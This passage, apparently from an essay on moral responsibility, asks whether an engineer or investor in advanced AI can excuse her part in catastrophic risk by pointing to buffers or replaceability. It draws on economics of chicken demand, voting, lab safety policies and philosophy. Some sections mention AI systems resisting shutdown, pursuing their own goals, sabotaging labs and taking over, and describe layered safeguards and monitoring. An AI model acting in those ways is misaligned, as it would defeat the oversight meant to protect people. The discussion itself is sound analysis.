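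Isaacs and colleagues start from large changes in demand, whose effects economists can measure. American hatcheries produced 8.32 billion broiler chicks in 1997 and 9.62 billion in 2017, while the population grew by 19 per cent and the average American ate 28 per cent more chicken. These totals aren't enough to work out how strongly production responds to demand, partly because farmers were also breeding heavier birds. The paper instead relies on an economic estimate that each extra chicken eaten leads to about 0.76 more chickens being raised. The figure is below one because extra demand raises the price, so other shoppers buy less.

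If a million extra purchases, scattered across the United States over a week, lead to 760,000 more chickens, they add 0.76 chickens each on average, so they can't all have a negligible expected effect. Yours is unlikely to be an exception. A million purchases is fewer than three per supermarket, and an average supermarket sells the meat of more than a thousand chickens a week. It would be strange if your purchase had almost no expected effect but would have had a large one if two or three more people had bought chicken at the same shop.

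The paper then puts a floor under one purchase without assuming that all purchases are alike. Take a batch of N purchases. The expected effect of one purchase is at least

(expected effect of the batch / N) − b × t.

Here t measures how precisely the shopper can predict the total. For a bell curve, it is the probability that the total falls within the likeliest stretch of width N. The other term, b, is a cap on how many chickens the batch could add per purchase. Isaacs and colleagues suppose that a shopper is about 95 per cent sure that Americans will eat between 9.58 and 9.62 billion chickens this year. For a batch of a million, t is then 0.04. They set b at 2, so the floor is

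0.76 − 2 × 0.04 = 0.68 chickens.

They warn against taking the number literally, but only very precise knowledge of the national total would bring the floor near zero. Richard's customer has that kind of knowledge. For a batch of 5,000 shirts, the average effect is 1, b is 1, and t is almost exactly 1, because she is practically certain that the total will fall within a stretch that wide. The formula gives a floor of 1 − 1 = 0, so her expected effect could be zero.

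Budolfson also argued that a shopper's signal would get lost over so many stages of the supply chain. Isaacs and colleagues answer with an example in which shops send their order changes by carrier pigeon, wholesalers pass them on by skywriting, and each message has only a 10 per cent chance of arriving. This cuts the expected effect of one purchase to a hundredth of what it was, but it does the same to each of a million purchases. If losses in transmission made single purchases negligible, they would make large changes in demand negligible too, which the 0.76 estimate contradicts. The same problem affects Budolfson's example of switching off a light, whose effect he thinks is lost to rounding when a power company adds up its meter readings. If the company rounds to the nearest thousand units, one unit has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing the rounded total by a thousand, so its expected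 effect is still about one unit.

Isaacs and colleagues also discuss a case by the philosopher Andrew Chignell that resembles Richard's but involves chickens. A restaurant chain orders a million chickens a month as long as it sells between 19.9 and 20 million sandwiches, as it has every month for ten years. If sales fell below that range, it would order 5,000 fewer. They calculate that eating twenty sandwiches, or one chicken's worth, still adds more than 0.08 chickens to the expected order, because ten years is only 120 months and the next one could be different. If a chicken suffers more than about twelve times as much as the diner gains from the twenty sandwiches, the meals do more expected harm than good. So for the excuse to work, the expected harm must be smaller than the good the act does, and not only below the average.

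*Ethical Veganism and Free Riding*, an article in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, still calls attempts to show that individual vegans have an effect unsuccessful or "at best inconclusive". For chicken, the replies seem stronger, since they give an estimate and Budolfson only describes the slack. But Budolfson has since pointed out that the models behind these replies also imply that some people in other situations have almost no effect. That is a problem for anyone who wants expected harm to explain every case. It also means that an engineer can't tell from the evidence about chickens whether she is in one of those other situations.

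### Elections, where polls locate the threshold

Voters know far more about their threshold than shoppers do. The rules say that it is half the votes, and polls show roughly how far away it is. Barnett (2020), in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*, works out when a vote is still worth casting for someone who cares equally about everybody. Let N be the number of citizens, b the average benefit to each of them if the better candidate wins, c the cost of voting, and d the chance that one vote makes or breaks a tie. If a coin toss settles ties, a decisive vote is worth half an election, so the expected benefit of voting is

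½ × b × N × d.

If d is at least 1/N, this is at least b/2, which is greater than c whenever b is more than twice c. Barnett's two conditions are therefore that the average citizen gains more than twice the cost of voting, and that the chance of being decisive is at least 1 divided by the number of citizens.

To see when d is that large, suppose a million other people vote and the underdog has a 10 per cent chance of winning. Barnett assumes that when a favourite fails to win a majority, she comes within ten points of her opponent at least half the time. In American Senate races between 2010 and 2018, beaten favourites did so about 92 per cent of the time. The favourite then has at least a 5 per cent chance of getting between 45 and 50 per cent of the vote. That range covers about 50,000 possible totals, and Barnett assumes that an exact tie is at least as likely as any lower total. So the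 chance of a tie is at least 0.05/50,000, or one in a million.

Ord (2023), in *Casting the Decisive Vote*, reached a similar result by assuming only that the forecast has a single peak. The chance of being decisive is then at least 2p/n, where p is the underdog's chance of winning and n is the number of other voters. This lower bound is 1/(5n) when p is 10 per cent and 1/(50n) when p is 1 per cent. Anyone with a single-peaked forecast who gives the underdog a fair chance therefore cannot consistently rule out a tie.

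Philosophers have made serious errors by overstating what polls tell us. Jason Brennan imagined an election with 122 million voters, each with a 50.5 per cent chance of supporting the better candidate, whose victory would be worth $33 billion. He calculated that the value of one vote is more than 2,600 orders of magnitude below a penny. Barnett shows that if the 50.5 per cent becomes exactly 50, the same model values the vote at over a million dollars. The model treats votes as independent coin tosses, so with 122 million voters even a half-point lean makes the result practically certain in advance. Real forecasts are far less certain. Ord mentions a 1985 election in which a single vote decided control of the upper house in the Australian state of Victoria. The tiny figure for Richard's T-shirts is open to the same doubt, because it depends on the far tail of a bell curve.

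Some voters, too, really are far from a threshold. *Why You Should Probably Not Vote to Change the Outcome* (2020) points out that a voter in an American presidential election could decide her state and still not change who wins, because the winner may not need its electoral votes. Ord gives the example of California, where a tie would probably mean that the Republicans had already won easily elsewhere.

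Liron and Enoch (2023), in *The Case for Voting to Change the Outcomes Is Weaker Than It May Seem*, object that forecasts can have two peaks. Say the polls put a candidate on 52 per cent, but they may have missed a group of voters who would bring her down to 48. Then 52 and 48 are both likely and 50 is not, so a close race in the polls may leave little chance of a tie. Liron and Enoch don't know how often this happens, but the example shows that someone can be unsure which side of a threshold the total will fall on and still be fairly sure that it won't fall at the threshold.

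### Could everyone who is willing breach the buffer?

Even if an engineer has good evidence of a buffer, her excuse may seem suspicious because all her colleagues can offer it too. Richard Chappell proposes a test for this in *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences*. It compares the number of people who would have to change their behaviour to get through the buffer with the number who would do so if they believed morality required it. Suppose a lab would release its model on the same day unless 200 engineers left, and only 50 would leave even if they thought they should. Those 50 can't affect the release date together any more than one of them can alone, so if each of them is excused for not preventing the release, they are also excused as a group.

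Chappell thinks that if 500 engineers would be willing to leave, none of them has special reason to be confident that the buffer will hold. That seems hasty, since each of them may know that the others are staying, perhaps because nobody has organised them. An engineer who knows this would be right that leaving alone achieves nothing, even though the 500 could delay the release by leaving together. The buffer may then excuse her from resigning alone, but it doesn't excuse her from finding out whether the others would join her.

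### What an AI contributor would have to know

To claim a buffer, someone who builds or funds advanced AI has to show that she is more like Richard's customer than like someone buying chicken.

- What is the buffer in? Spare engineers might protect a release date without protecting the quality of the model, and a surplus of investors does nothing to show that a lab has spare chips.
- How far away is the next threshold, and how does she know? It isn't enough that her lab is large or wasteful. If she has a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong, and would do the average harm if she were, she should expect to do at least a hundredth of the average.
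- Does the slack stay fixed, or does somebody top it up? Richard prints 20,000 shirts whether he sells 14,000 or 16,000. A lab that always plans for the staff it has plus a margin will change its plans when she joins or leaves.
- Does her contribution last? A vote counts in one election only, whereas an unsold chicken affects later orders. If her work or money stays in the system, she has to consider every later threshold as well as the next one.
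- Does her view of the buffer fit her view of the danger? An engineer who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe can't simply assume that the threshold is out of reach. She could say that the forecast has two peaks, because AI will turn out to be either quite safe or so dangerous that her part is superfluous, but she would need evidence for that.

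## Does the risk of AI catastrophe rise smoothly, in steps or behind buffers?

Whether an AI contributor is inside a buffer depends on how the risk of catastrophe changes with capability. Let x be the capability that developers have accumulated, and R(x) the probability of a catastrophe if development stops at x. One more unit of work increases x slightly, and its expected harm depends on how much R(x) rises as a result.

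On a smooth curve, every gain in capability adds a little risk, as it would if each new model gave would-be weapon makers slightly better advice. On a stepped curve, the risk stays level and then jumps, perhaps when a system first becomes able to resist a shutdown. On a buffered curve, the risk stays level up to a known point, like the sales figure at which Richard prints more T-shirts. Stepped and buffered curves can have the same shape, but only on a buffered curve do the people doing the work know where the flat part ends.

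### A step that nobody can locate

Suppose the risk jumps by an amount J at a single threshold, and an engineer doesn't know where the threshold is. Let f(x) be her probability density for its position, which is the chance, per unit of capability, that it lies near x. If her work moves the field from x to x + Δ, the chance that this crosses the threshold is about f(x) × Δ. So

expected increase in risk ≈ f(x) × Δ × J.

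Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next 100 points of capability, and that crossing it raises the risk of catastrophe by 20 percentage points. Each point of progress then has a 1 in 100 chance of crossing the threshold, so it adds 0.2 percentage points of expected risk, and a hundredth of a point adds 0.002. The expected increase in risk grows steadily from 0 to 20 percentage points, even though the actual increase happens in a single jump. Someone who doesn't know where the threshold lies should therefore expect to do as much harm as they would if risk rose smoothly at the same average rate.

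The formula also covers buffers. If the engineer knew that the threshold was at point 60, f would be zero at point 30 and her work there would add nothing. Anyone who says there is a buffer is claiming that f is practically zero where the field is now.

A long run of safe progress doesn't establish that. Suppose the field covers the first 50 points and clearly hasn't crossed the threshold. The threshold must then be in the remaining 50, so the chance of crossing it at the next point has doubled from 1 to 2 per cent. If she had started out thinking there was a 50 per cent chance of no threshold, the chance per point would still have risen, from 0.5 to about 0.67 per cent.

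### How smoothly has capability grown?

The broadest measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from more than fifty benchmarks and scales so that GPT-5 scores 150. Globaia, a site that charts AI progress, shows the best model's score rising from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Epoch AI found that the top score rose in a straight line, by 14 points a year, after the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, appeared in September 2024. Models without this ability improved by only 6 points a year.

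The length of the tasks that AI can complete has also grown fairly steadily. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, measures the length of software tasks by how long they would take a skilled person, and finds the length at which AI agents succeed half the time. Globaia reports that this length grew from two seconds in 2019 to about 17 hours in April 2026, and that it has recently been doubling every 129 days. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

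AI progress could have been much less smooth than it was. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) reviewed the year to August 2025, when labs had greatly scaled up their training. He had thought there were reasonably good arguments for expecting very fast progress, but found it only somewhat faster than before, with no very large jumps. The length of tasks AI could complete was doubling around every 135 days, compared with about every 185 in 2024.

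Epoch AI also found a clear acceleration in several measures of AI progress at about the time reasoning models arrived, though progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check. But a change of pace doesn't create a period in which extra work adds nothing, so no contributor can use it as an excuse.

All this evidence is about capability, and risk could still rise in steps. An index built from fifty benchmarks will hide a sudden gain in any one of them, and there may be no benchmark for the dangerous ability.

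### Abilities that arrive suddenly

An ability can appear abruptly even when the skills behind it improve smoothly. For example, if an attack needs 100 steps in a row to succeed, a model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will complete the attack 0.6 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step it succeeds 37 per cent of the time, and at 99.9 per cent it succeeds 90 per cent of the time. Anyone who tested only the whole attack would see it almost always fail and then, a model or two later, often succeed.

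Releases add another kind of jump, because capability that builds up inside a lab for months reaches the public in one day. Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that disclosures of software vulnerabilities spiked after Claude Mythos, one of Anthropic's models, and took this as a sign that AI was finding such flaws at scale. Disclosing a flaw usually helps to fix it, so the spike isn't a measure of harm. But it shows how quickly a new model can change one field while the overall index moves by a few points.

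Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* has a section on models that might pursue goals of their own, which lists among the limitations that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale". Anthropic is therefore allowing that there may be a step and that it can't tell where.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The most important possible step is the automation of AI research. If better models speed up the work that produces better models, a small contribution could set off a large, rapid rise in risk.

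The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks on the assessment. They studied internal performance data and figures on computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, its models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and have gained about 29 a year since.

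The estimate is shaky, because it falls to 1.4 times the old pace when models from other labs are included, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. What matters more for the shape of the curve is whether the speed-up feeds on itself. A toy model shows why. Suppose each point of capability that people add enables AI to add r further points, each of which enables r more. One point of human progress then leads to

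1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r) points,

as long as r is below 1. That makes 2 points if r is 0.5, and 10 if r is 0.9. If r reaches 1, the sum grows without limit until something else, such as a shortage of chips, stops it. Every link in this loop could be perfectly smooth, and there would still be a cliff near r = 1.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) breaks the real loop into three links: better models supply more research labour, the labour adds to the total research effort, and the effort produces better models. Davidson thinks METR's findings strengthen the case for the first link considerably but for the second only slightly, because researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Davidson concludes that it "could still go either way".

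Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the labour effect must already be very large. If labour and chips for experiments matter equally, the pace of discovery grows with the square root of labour when chips stay on trend. Doubling overall progress requires discoveries to come two or three times as fast, which would take four to nine times as much labour. Allowing for easy ideas running out, Cotra roughly guesses that the present multiple is ten. Anthropic's staff reported a similar multiple, about twelve, in informal polls.

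Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, does not believe such figures. If AI made each researcher even seven times faster, Anthropic should prefer firing 98 per cent of its researchers to giving up its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was to give up 40 per cent of their headcount, which implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic also gave its researchers more chips for experiments, as any sensible company would if its researchers became more productive. In one model, doubling the growth of those chips would by itself speed up progress 1.24 times.

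The two sides forecast very different futures from the same data. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect that some time in 2027 a company would rather have AIs alone do its research than the best human team working without AI, unless somebody deliberately slows progress. Globaia notes that if the acceleration was a one-time jump, 2027 will bring roughly two years of progress at the old pace, compared with four or five if it is a loop. Nobody can yet tell which it is. An engineer who takes both views seriously has to spread her f over the next several years, including this one.

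### Safeguards, staged release and chips

Risk might stay flat as AI capability rises if safeguards absorb the increase. Anthropic (2026) describes a plan with four layers: controls on who gets access, filters that check prompts and answers in real time, slower monitoring for misuse, and a rapid response to new ways of getting around the other three. If each layer misses 10 per cent of attacks and the layers fail independently, 1 attack in 10,000 gets through. If better AI helps attackers raise the miss rate to 20 per cent per layer, 16 in 10,000 get through. Layers like these keep the risk low, but it still rises, slowly at first and then steeply, and faster still if the layers share a weakness.

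Staged release gives a new model to trusted users before everyone else, so that people can find problems while few can exploit them. This protects against misuse by the public, but much less against a model that does damage inside the lab. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) identifies systems used heavily within AI companies as the most likely near-term source of sabotage by AI.

The supply of chips is a more promising buffer for the engineer. If her lab has more good ideas than it can test, one more idea may wait in a queue and change nothing for months. Davidson still finds it plausible that chips will cap the speed-up from automated research at several times today's pace, but research could become much faster before reaching that cap. METR saw no clear bottleneck over the next 12 months, although it wasn't confident and Anthropic redacted part of its analysis.

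An engineer's work may also reduce the buffer she relies on. Much algorithmic research consists of getting more out of each chip, and Cotra notes that Anthropic has called such innovations "compute multipliers". If the supply of chips limits the field, someone who gets 1 per cent more out of each chip has loosened that limit by about 1 per cent. An investor who buys new shares loosens it more directly.

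### How well do labs know where the lines are?

The labs should be best placed to know where a buffer ends. Several capability thresholds in Anthropic's policy mark where it thinks stronger precautions become necessary, and the one for AI research is the most exact. Under version 3.4, in force since July 2026, Anthropic will consider this threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress.

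For that, Anthropic must observe or expect overall capability to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. It must also be plausible that automation is substantially responsible, so that the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, a 9-fold scale-up. At double the rate, the year's scale-up would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Making researchers twice as productive would not be enough, because doubling research inputs doesn't necessarily double progress.

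Anthropic has become less sure how far it is from such lines. Its original policy included a sixfold scaling buffer between the models it tested and dangerous ones. It dropped the figure in 2024, saying the science of evaluation was too immature to predict exactly how large the buffer should be. It thought this posed little risk while capability improved fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions later. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI research threshold, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

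Outside reviewers have been less sure still. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research by Opus 4.6 was very low, but found that the company's evidence didn't adequately support this. The evidence included a small staff survey in which Anthropic counted a missing answer as a no. In the public version of an August document, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic called it plausible in the private version that the true figure exceeded 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly passed the threshold already.

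By November Anthropic had changed its answer. In an early version of its share prospectus, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amendment of 10 November, also quoted there, it wrote that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected of future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

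The threshold is meant to give early warning. Crossing it is not itself a catastrophe, and METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. Yet even though Anthropic set the threshold itself and measures the relevant quantity, with data that nobody outside has in full, the best-informed people couldn't say to within a few months when the company crossed it. The point at which people would lose control of AI has no agreed definition and no instrument to measure it, so an engineer who says she knows that this point is comfortably far away is claiming to know more than her employer does.

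### A higher level or an earlier date

So far, we have assumed that one more unit of work makes the field end up slightly more capable than it otherwise would. This holds only if something stops development. If governments halt it on a fixed date, for example, the work the engineer did before then raises the capability level at which the field stops, and the formula f(x) × Δ × J applies, with x as the stopping level.

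Now suppose nothing stops the field. It will pass every threshold with or without her, and she only brings the date forward. The same is true if governments limit capability instead of setting a stopping date, because the field would stop at the same level but reach it earlier. If capability grows by v points a day and she adds Δ points, everything after that happens Δ/v days sooner. At 14 points a year, the frontier moves about 0.04 points a day, so adding 0.0004 points brings everything after it forward by a hundredth of a day, or about 15 minutes.

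The harm in that case is lost preparation time. People could use those minutes to learn how to control more capable systems, secure the labs against theft or pass laws. If each extra day of preparation lowers the risk of catastrophe by some amount, then

expected increase in risk ≈ (Δ/v) × (reduction in risk per day).

The benefit of a day's delay can be far smaller than the first formula suggests, or even zero if people would waste the time. Globaia reports that about 6 per cent of Anthropic's research computing went to safety in one week of July 2026. That figure is on the low side because work that helped safety and capability equally counted as capability. A day's delay helps more when more people are preparing. It may also help more when little time is left, if people do the most valuable preparation first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment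 researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. Anyone who agrees must think the days now being lost are very valuable.

Faster progress has a mixed effect on this calculation. When the whole field moves twice as fast, a fixed addition to capability saves only half as much time. But the engineer is probably adding more, because she has the same AI tools as everyone else. If the feedback loop is strong, her addition also grows after she makes it, by a factor of 1/(1 − r) in the toy model.

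The distinction between timing and level matters to the excuse because an engineer who says the field would get there a day later without her admits that she affects the timing, while denying that she affects the level. She may well be right that the field will get there anyway. For the excuse to hold, she must also show that nobody would use the extra time well, or that the delay would itself do harm.

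### The expected harm of one more unit of work

Judging by the evidence from 2025 and 2026, overall AI capability grows continuously, though its pace changes. The risk of catastrophe may rise in steps, especially because of automated research, but nobody knows where those steps are. Safeguards and chip shortages limit the risk but don't stop it from rising. The best estimate of a contributor's expected harm therefore uses a smooth, rising risk curve, even if the true curve has sudden jumps. A small piece of work adds a small amount of risk, in proportion to its size, by making AI more capable, bringing capabilities forward, or both.

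This rules out the simplest form of the excuse, that one contributor's expected harm is zero because she is surely nowhere near a threshold. Her expected harm may still differ from the average. Risk may rise more steeply now than it did in 2019, when AI agents managed two-second tasks, and if the dangerous region lies in the next few years, a unit of work now adds more risk than the historical average. If she is confident that the dangerous region is much further off, her expected harm is lower, but Anthropic's record with its own threshold gives her little reason for that confidence.

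Some contributors may still have small buffers of their own. If an engineer finishes her part a month before launch, but the launch has to wait for somebody else's chips, she hasn't brought it forward. The extra month may still matter if the next model builds on her work.

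## Does it matter that someone else would do the job or supply the money?

An engineer may accept that her work adds to the risk and still say that the lab would hire somebody else to do it. This defence depends on how easily she can be replaced, not on how much she contributes. An investor who puts $1 billion into a lab contributes a great deal, but he is easy to replace if other funds want the same shares. An engineer who maintains obscure training software may contribute very little, but the lab can't easily replace her if nobody else understands the code.

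In 1975 the philosopher Jonathan Glover published a paper on the plea that "it makes no difference whether or not I do it" (translated into Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, 2003). His main example is a scientist who thinks his country shouldn't be developing chemical and biological weapons but works on them anyway, because he knows that someone else will if he doesn't. Glover points out that the same plea would excuse a hired killer or a gas chamber guard, since somebody will always take those jobs. Yet he thinks anyone who judges acts by the difference they make will find the plea very hard to answer.

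Glover has an answer to the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each takes one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. A week later they have moral doubts, so each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the hundred bowls. Because no villager would notice the loss of one bean, each bandit believes he has harmed nobody, yet the bowls are empty. Glover concludes that where harm is a matter of degree, each bandit does a hundredth of the noticeable harm. But if another bandit is waiting outside the village to replace anyone who drops out, a bandit who stays at home saves no beans, and dividing up the harm does not answer the argument that someone else would do it.

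### Subtracting the replacement

The best-known case of replacement comes from Bernard Williams's half of *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. He has small children and poor health, and he can't find work. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he opposes such research. The older chemist replies that the laboratory won't go away if George refuses, and that the job will go to a man without such scruples, who will probably pursue the research more zealously.

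MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, supplies the arithmetic. If a charity worker saves ten lives a week and her replacement would have saved nine, she makes a difference of one life a week. A lab may fail to find a replacement, so we also need the probability r that it finds one:

net effect = own effect − r × replacement's effect.

Take the engineer whose year of work does 11 deaths' worth of expected harm. Suppose that the next candidate would do nine-tenths as much, and that the lab has an 80 per cent chance of hiring him. Her net effect is

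11 − 0.8 × 9.9 = 3.08 deaths.

Replacement has removed almost three-quarters of the harm, but three expected deaths are still a lot. The figure would fall to a millionth of her own effect only if a replacement were practically certain to appear and matched her output almost exactly.

The result can also be negative. If George would do 10 units of harm and the keener man would certainly do 15 in his place, George reduces the harm by 5 units when he takes the job. His defence would then be a different one, that he is doing good, and it depends on his working less effectively than the keener man. Glover doubts that people can keep this up. A scientist who works as slowly as he can without getting fired has to deceive his colleagues every day, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life.

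### How replaceable is an AI engineer?

80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit that MacAskill co-founded, used to give more weight to the argument that someone else would do the job. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), it apologised for having sometimes suggested that a worker's direct impact is typically near zero, and for using this as a partial defence of harmful jobs. It pointed out that the employer may not find anyone else at the same salary, and that the person who gets the offer is probably better than the next candidate. It suggested asking employers what they would do if they couldn't hire you.

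Whether someone else would do the job depends partly on how the lab hires. If it has a fixed number of posts and ranks the applicants, the next one on the list gets the post when somebody declines. If it hires everyone who clears a certain bar, a refusal leaves it with one engineer fewer. Even when the lab does find a replacement, some work may be lost to delay. If it takes three months to fill a post that the person who declined would have held for three years, the replacement does at most 33 of the 36 months' work.

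High pay suggests that the best AI researchers are scarce. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. That summer the *New York Times* reported that Meta had recruited the researcher Matt Deitke with a package worth about $250 million over four years. A company that could get an equally good researcher at an ordinary salary would have no reason to pay so much, unless it mainly wanted to weaken a rival or learn its methods.

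But only a small number of stars received these offers, so they are weak evidence about most engineers. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division, evidently because it thought it could do without those people, even while it was paying fortunes for a few others. An ordinary engineer may be much easier to replace than the headlines suggest, though she also has a smaller effect.

By 2026 the replacement might also be a machine. Judging by Tadepalli's figures, such replacement was still limited at OpenAI, since the typical researcher there would have given up fewer than half of the research staff to keep the best models. If models can someday do all of a lab's research at a competitive cost, r will be close to 1 for nearly every engineer, but the lab will then have little reason to keep paying her.

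A lab that fills its vacancy may also create one elsewhere. Suppose it replaces her with someone from a rival, which then has to find a replacement of its own. Let r be the probability that a lab fills any such vacancy, and q the probability that the new person comes from outside the leading labs. The probability P that the field ends up with as many people as before is then

P = r[q + (1 − q)P], so P = rq / [1 − r(1 − q)].

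If labs fill 90 per cent of their vacancies but find only a fifth of their recruits outside the field, then P, the chance that the field replaces her, is 0.18/0.28, or about 0.64. Her own lab has a 90 per cent chance of replacing her, but there is about a 36 per cent chance that the field ends up one person short. Someone who fears extinction should care about the whole field, because any lab in it might build the system that kills everyone.

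When a researcher refuses a job at an AI lab, the effect also depends on what her replacement would have done otherwise. If he leaves safety research at a university to take the job, her refusal means that research doesn't get done. But she is now free to do something useful herself. Glover thinks this favours refusing, because she chooses her work by its value to society, while the other applicants for a weapons job probably don't.

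### New money and existing shares

For an investor, r is the probability that somebody else would supply the same money on the same terms. It is lowest when a company is young and few people will back it. In 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX put about $500 million into Anthropic, nearly all of the money the company raised in that round. FTX then collapsed, and in 2024 its administrators sold the stake for about $1.3 billion, which went to FTX's creditors, not to Anthropic.

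A public offering can include both kinds of share, and the prospectus lists how many of each. Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic's planned offering sells $60 billion of new shares and that orders exactly match the shares on sale. An investor who withdraws a $10,000 order removes one six-millionth of the demand. If the share price fell in the same proportion, Anthropic would raise $10,000 less and nobody would have replaced him, so r would be 0. If the price fell by only a tenth as much, Anthropic would raise $1,000 less and r would be 0.9. If the banks already had more orders than shares and kept the price the same, other buyers would take his shares and r would be 1.

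Someone who refuses to buy a company's existing shares affects the company only through the share price. When some investors sell, others have to hold more of the company and want a slightly higher return for the extra risk. That return is the company's cost of capital, and when it rises, some projects are no longer worth funding. The economists Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen calculated the size of this effect, which depends on how much of the world's wealth the objectors own, how much of the market they avoid, and how closely the avoided shares move with the rest. Because most companies' shares move together, other investors can hold more of the avoided ones without taking on much extra risk. Berk and van Binsbergen found that the effect of existing divestment is too small to change companies' decisions. By their estimate, objectors would need to own more than 80 per cent of all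 investable wealth to shift the cost of capital by more than 1 per cent.

Their model may understate the effect. In 1986, the economist Andrei Shleifer found that share prices rose when companies joined the S&P 500 and index funds had to buy them. That shouldn't happen if buyers were perfectly replaceable, though later researchers found that the effect had shrunk. The remaining investors would also find it harder to absorb the shares of a $2 trillion company than those of a small one. But a person with $10,000 of existing shares still has little influence, so the replacement excuse is stronger for him than for most engineers.

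An investor might do more by voting than by selling his shares. Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales compared selling or boycotting ("exit") with voting as a shareholder ("voice"). In their model, voice produces the best outcome for society if most investors care even slightly about other people, while exit does so only if everybody cares a good deal. Suppose a safety measure would cost a company $1 billion and spare everyone else $2 billion of damage. If a shareholder who owned one part in 200 million of the company cast the deciding vote, he would be spending $5 to prevent $2 billion of damage, so he would need very little goodwill to vote for the measure. If most shareholders are purely selfish, exit works better.

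All this assumes that shareholders can outvote management. At Meta they can't, because Mark Zuckerberg's special shares carry most of the votes. An investor who hopes to influence a lab should find out who controls it before buying in.

### What full replacement leaves standing

If the excuse is entirely true, and the lab is certain to replace the engineer with someone exactly like her, then her taking the job makes no difference to the benefits of the work or to the harm. She can't say that the dangers would exist without her and also take credit for the medicines her models help to discover. Likewise, an investor can't say that someone else would have bought his shares and also claim to be financing progress.

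Even if someone else would take the job, a researcher's choice to take it still matters in whatever ways she differs from that person. MacAskill's argument for taking well-paid but controversial jobs relies on such a difference, because an altruist could give away most of a salary that a typical replacement would keep. Someone like Carlsmith, who went to Anthropic hoping to do good there, likewise has to expect to do the job differently from whoever would otherwise have had it.

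Another objection is that she would be doing the harm herself. As 80,000 Hours put it in 2015, it is wrong to shoot someone even if a hitman is about to shoot him anyway. Williams held that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. Utilitarians, who want the greatest total happiness, would tell George to take the job. Williams thought this answer was wrong and that it treats George as a mere channel for other people's plans.

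Glover objects that some people keep their hands clean while others suffer for it. He is criticising the novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn's maxim that lies may come into the world and even rule it, but not through me. The objection is fair against George, because his refusal lets the keener man do more damage. But it doesn't apply to an engineer whose replacement would be exactly like her. If her work makes no difference, nobody else is worse off when she refuses, so even a weak moral reason against the work could be enough to justify refusing, unless she badly needs the salary.

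In this respect she is unlike Jim in Williams's other famous example. Soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives, and their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots one himself. Williams thought that Jim should probably accept, and the obvious reason is that nineteen people would live. Oskar Schindler, another of MacAskill's examples, ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately kept them inefficient, and used his profits to save about 1,200 Jews. Both cases show that taking part in something terrible can be right when it makes things much better, so an engineer who says she makes no difference can't appeal to either.

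MacAskill replies to Williams that George's reason for refusing depends on his own deep commitments. Many graduates have no commitment against working for an oil company, and a campaigner with one may be mistaken about what it requires. Friedrich Engels hated his job in a capitalist firm but kept it to support Karl Marx, and MacAskill sees integrity in that. But the engineer who thinks AI may kill everyone, and who would vote to slow it down, already has such a commitment. She could follow Engels's example only if her job paid for something that nobody else would fund.

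Her excuse may also depend on other people accepting the same excuse. Suppose ten other people could do her job, and each would take it with probability p, independently of the rest. The lab then replaces her with probability

r = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰.

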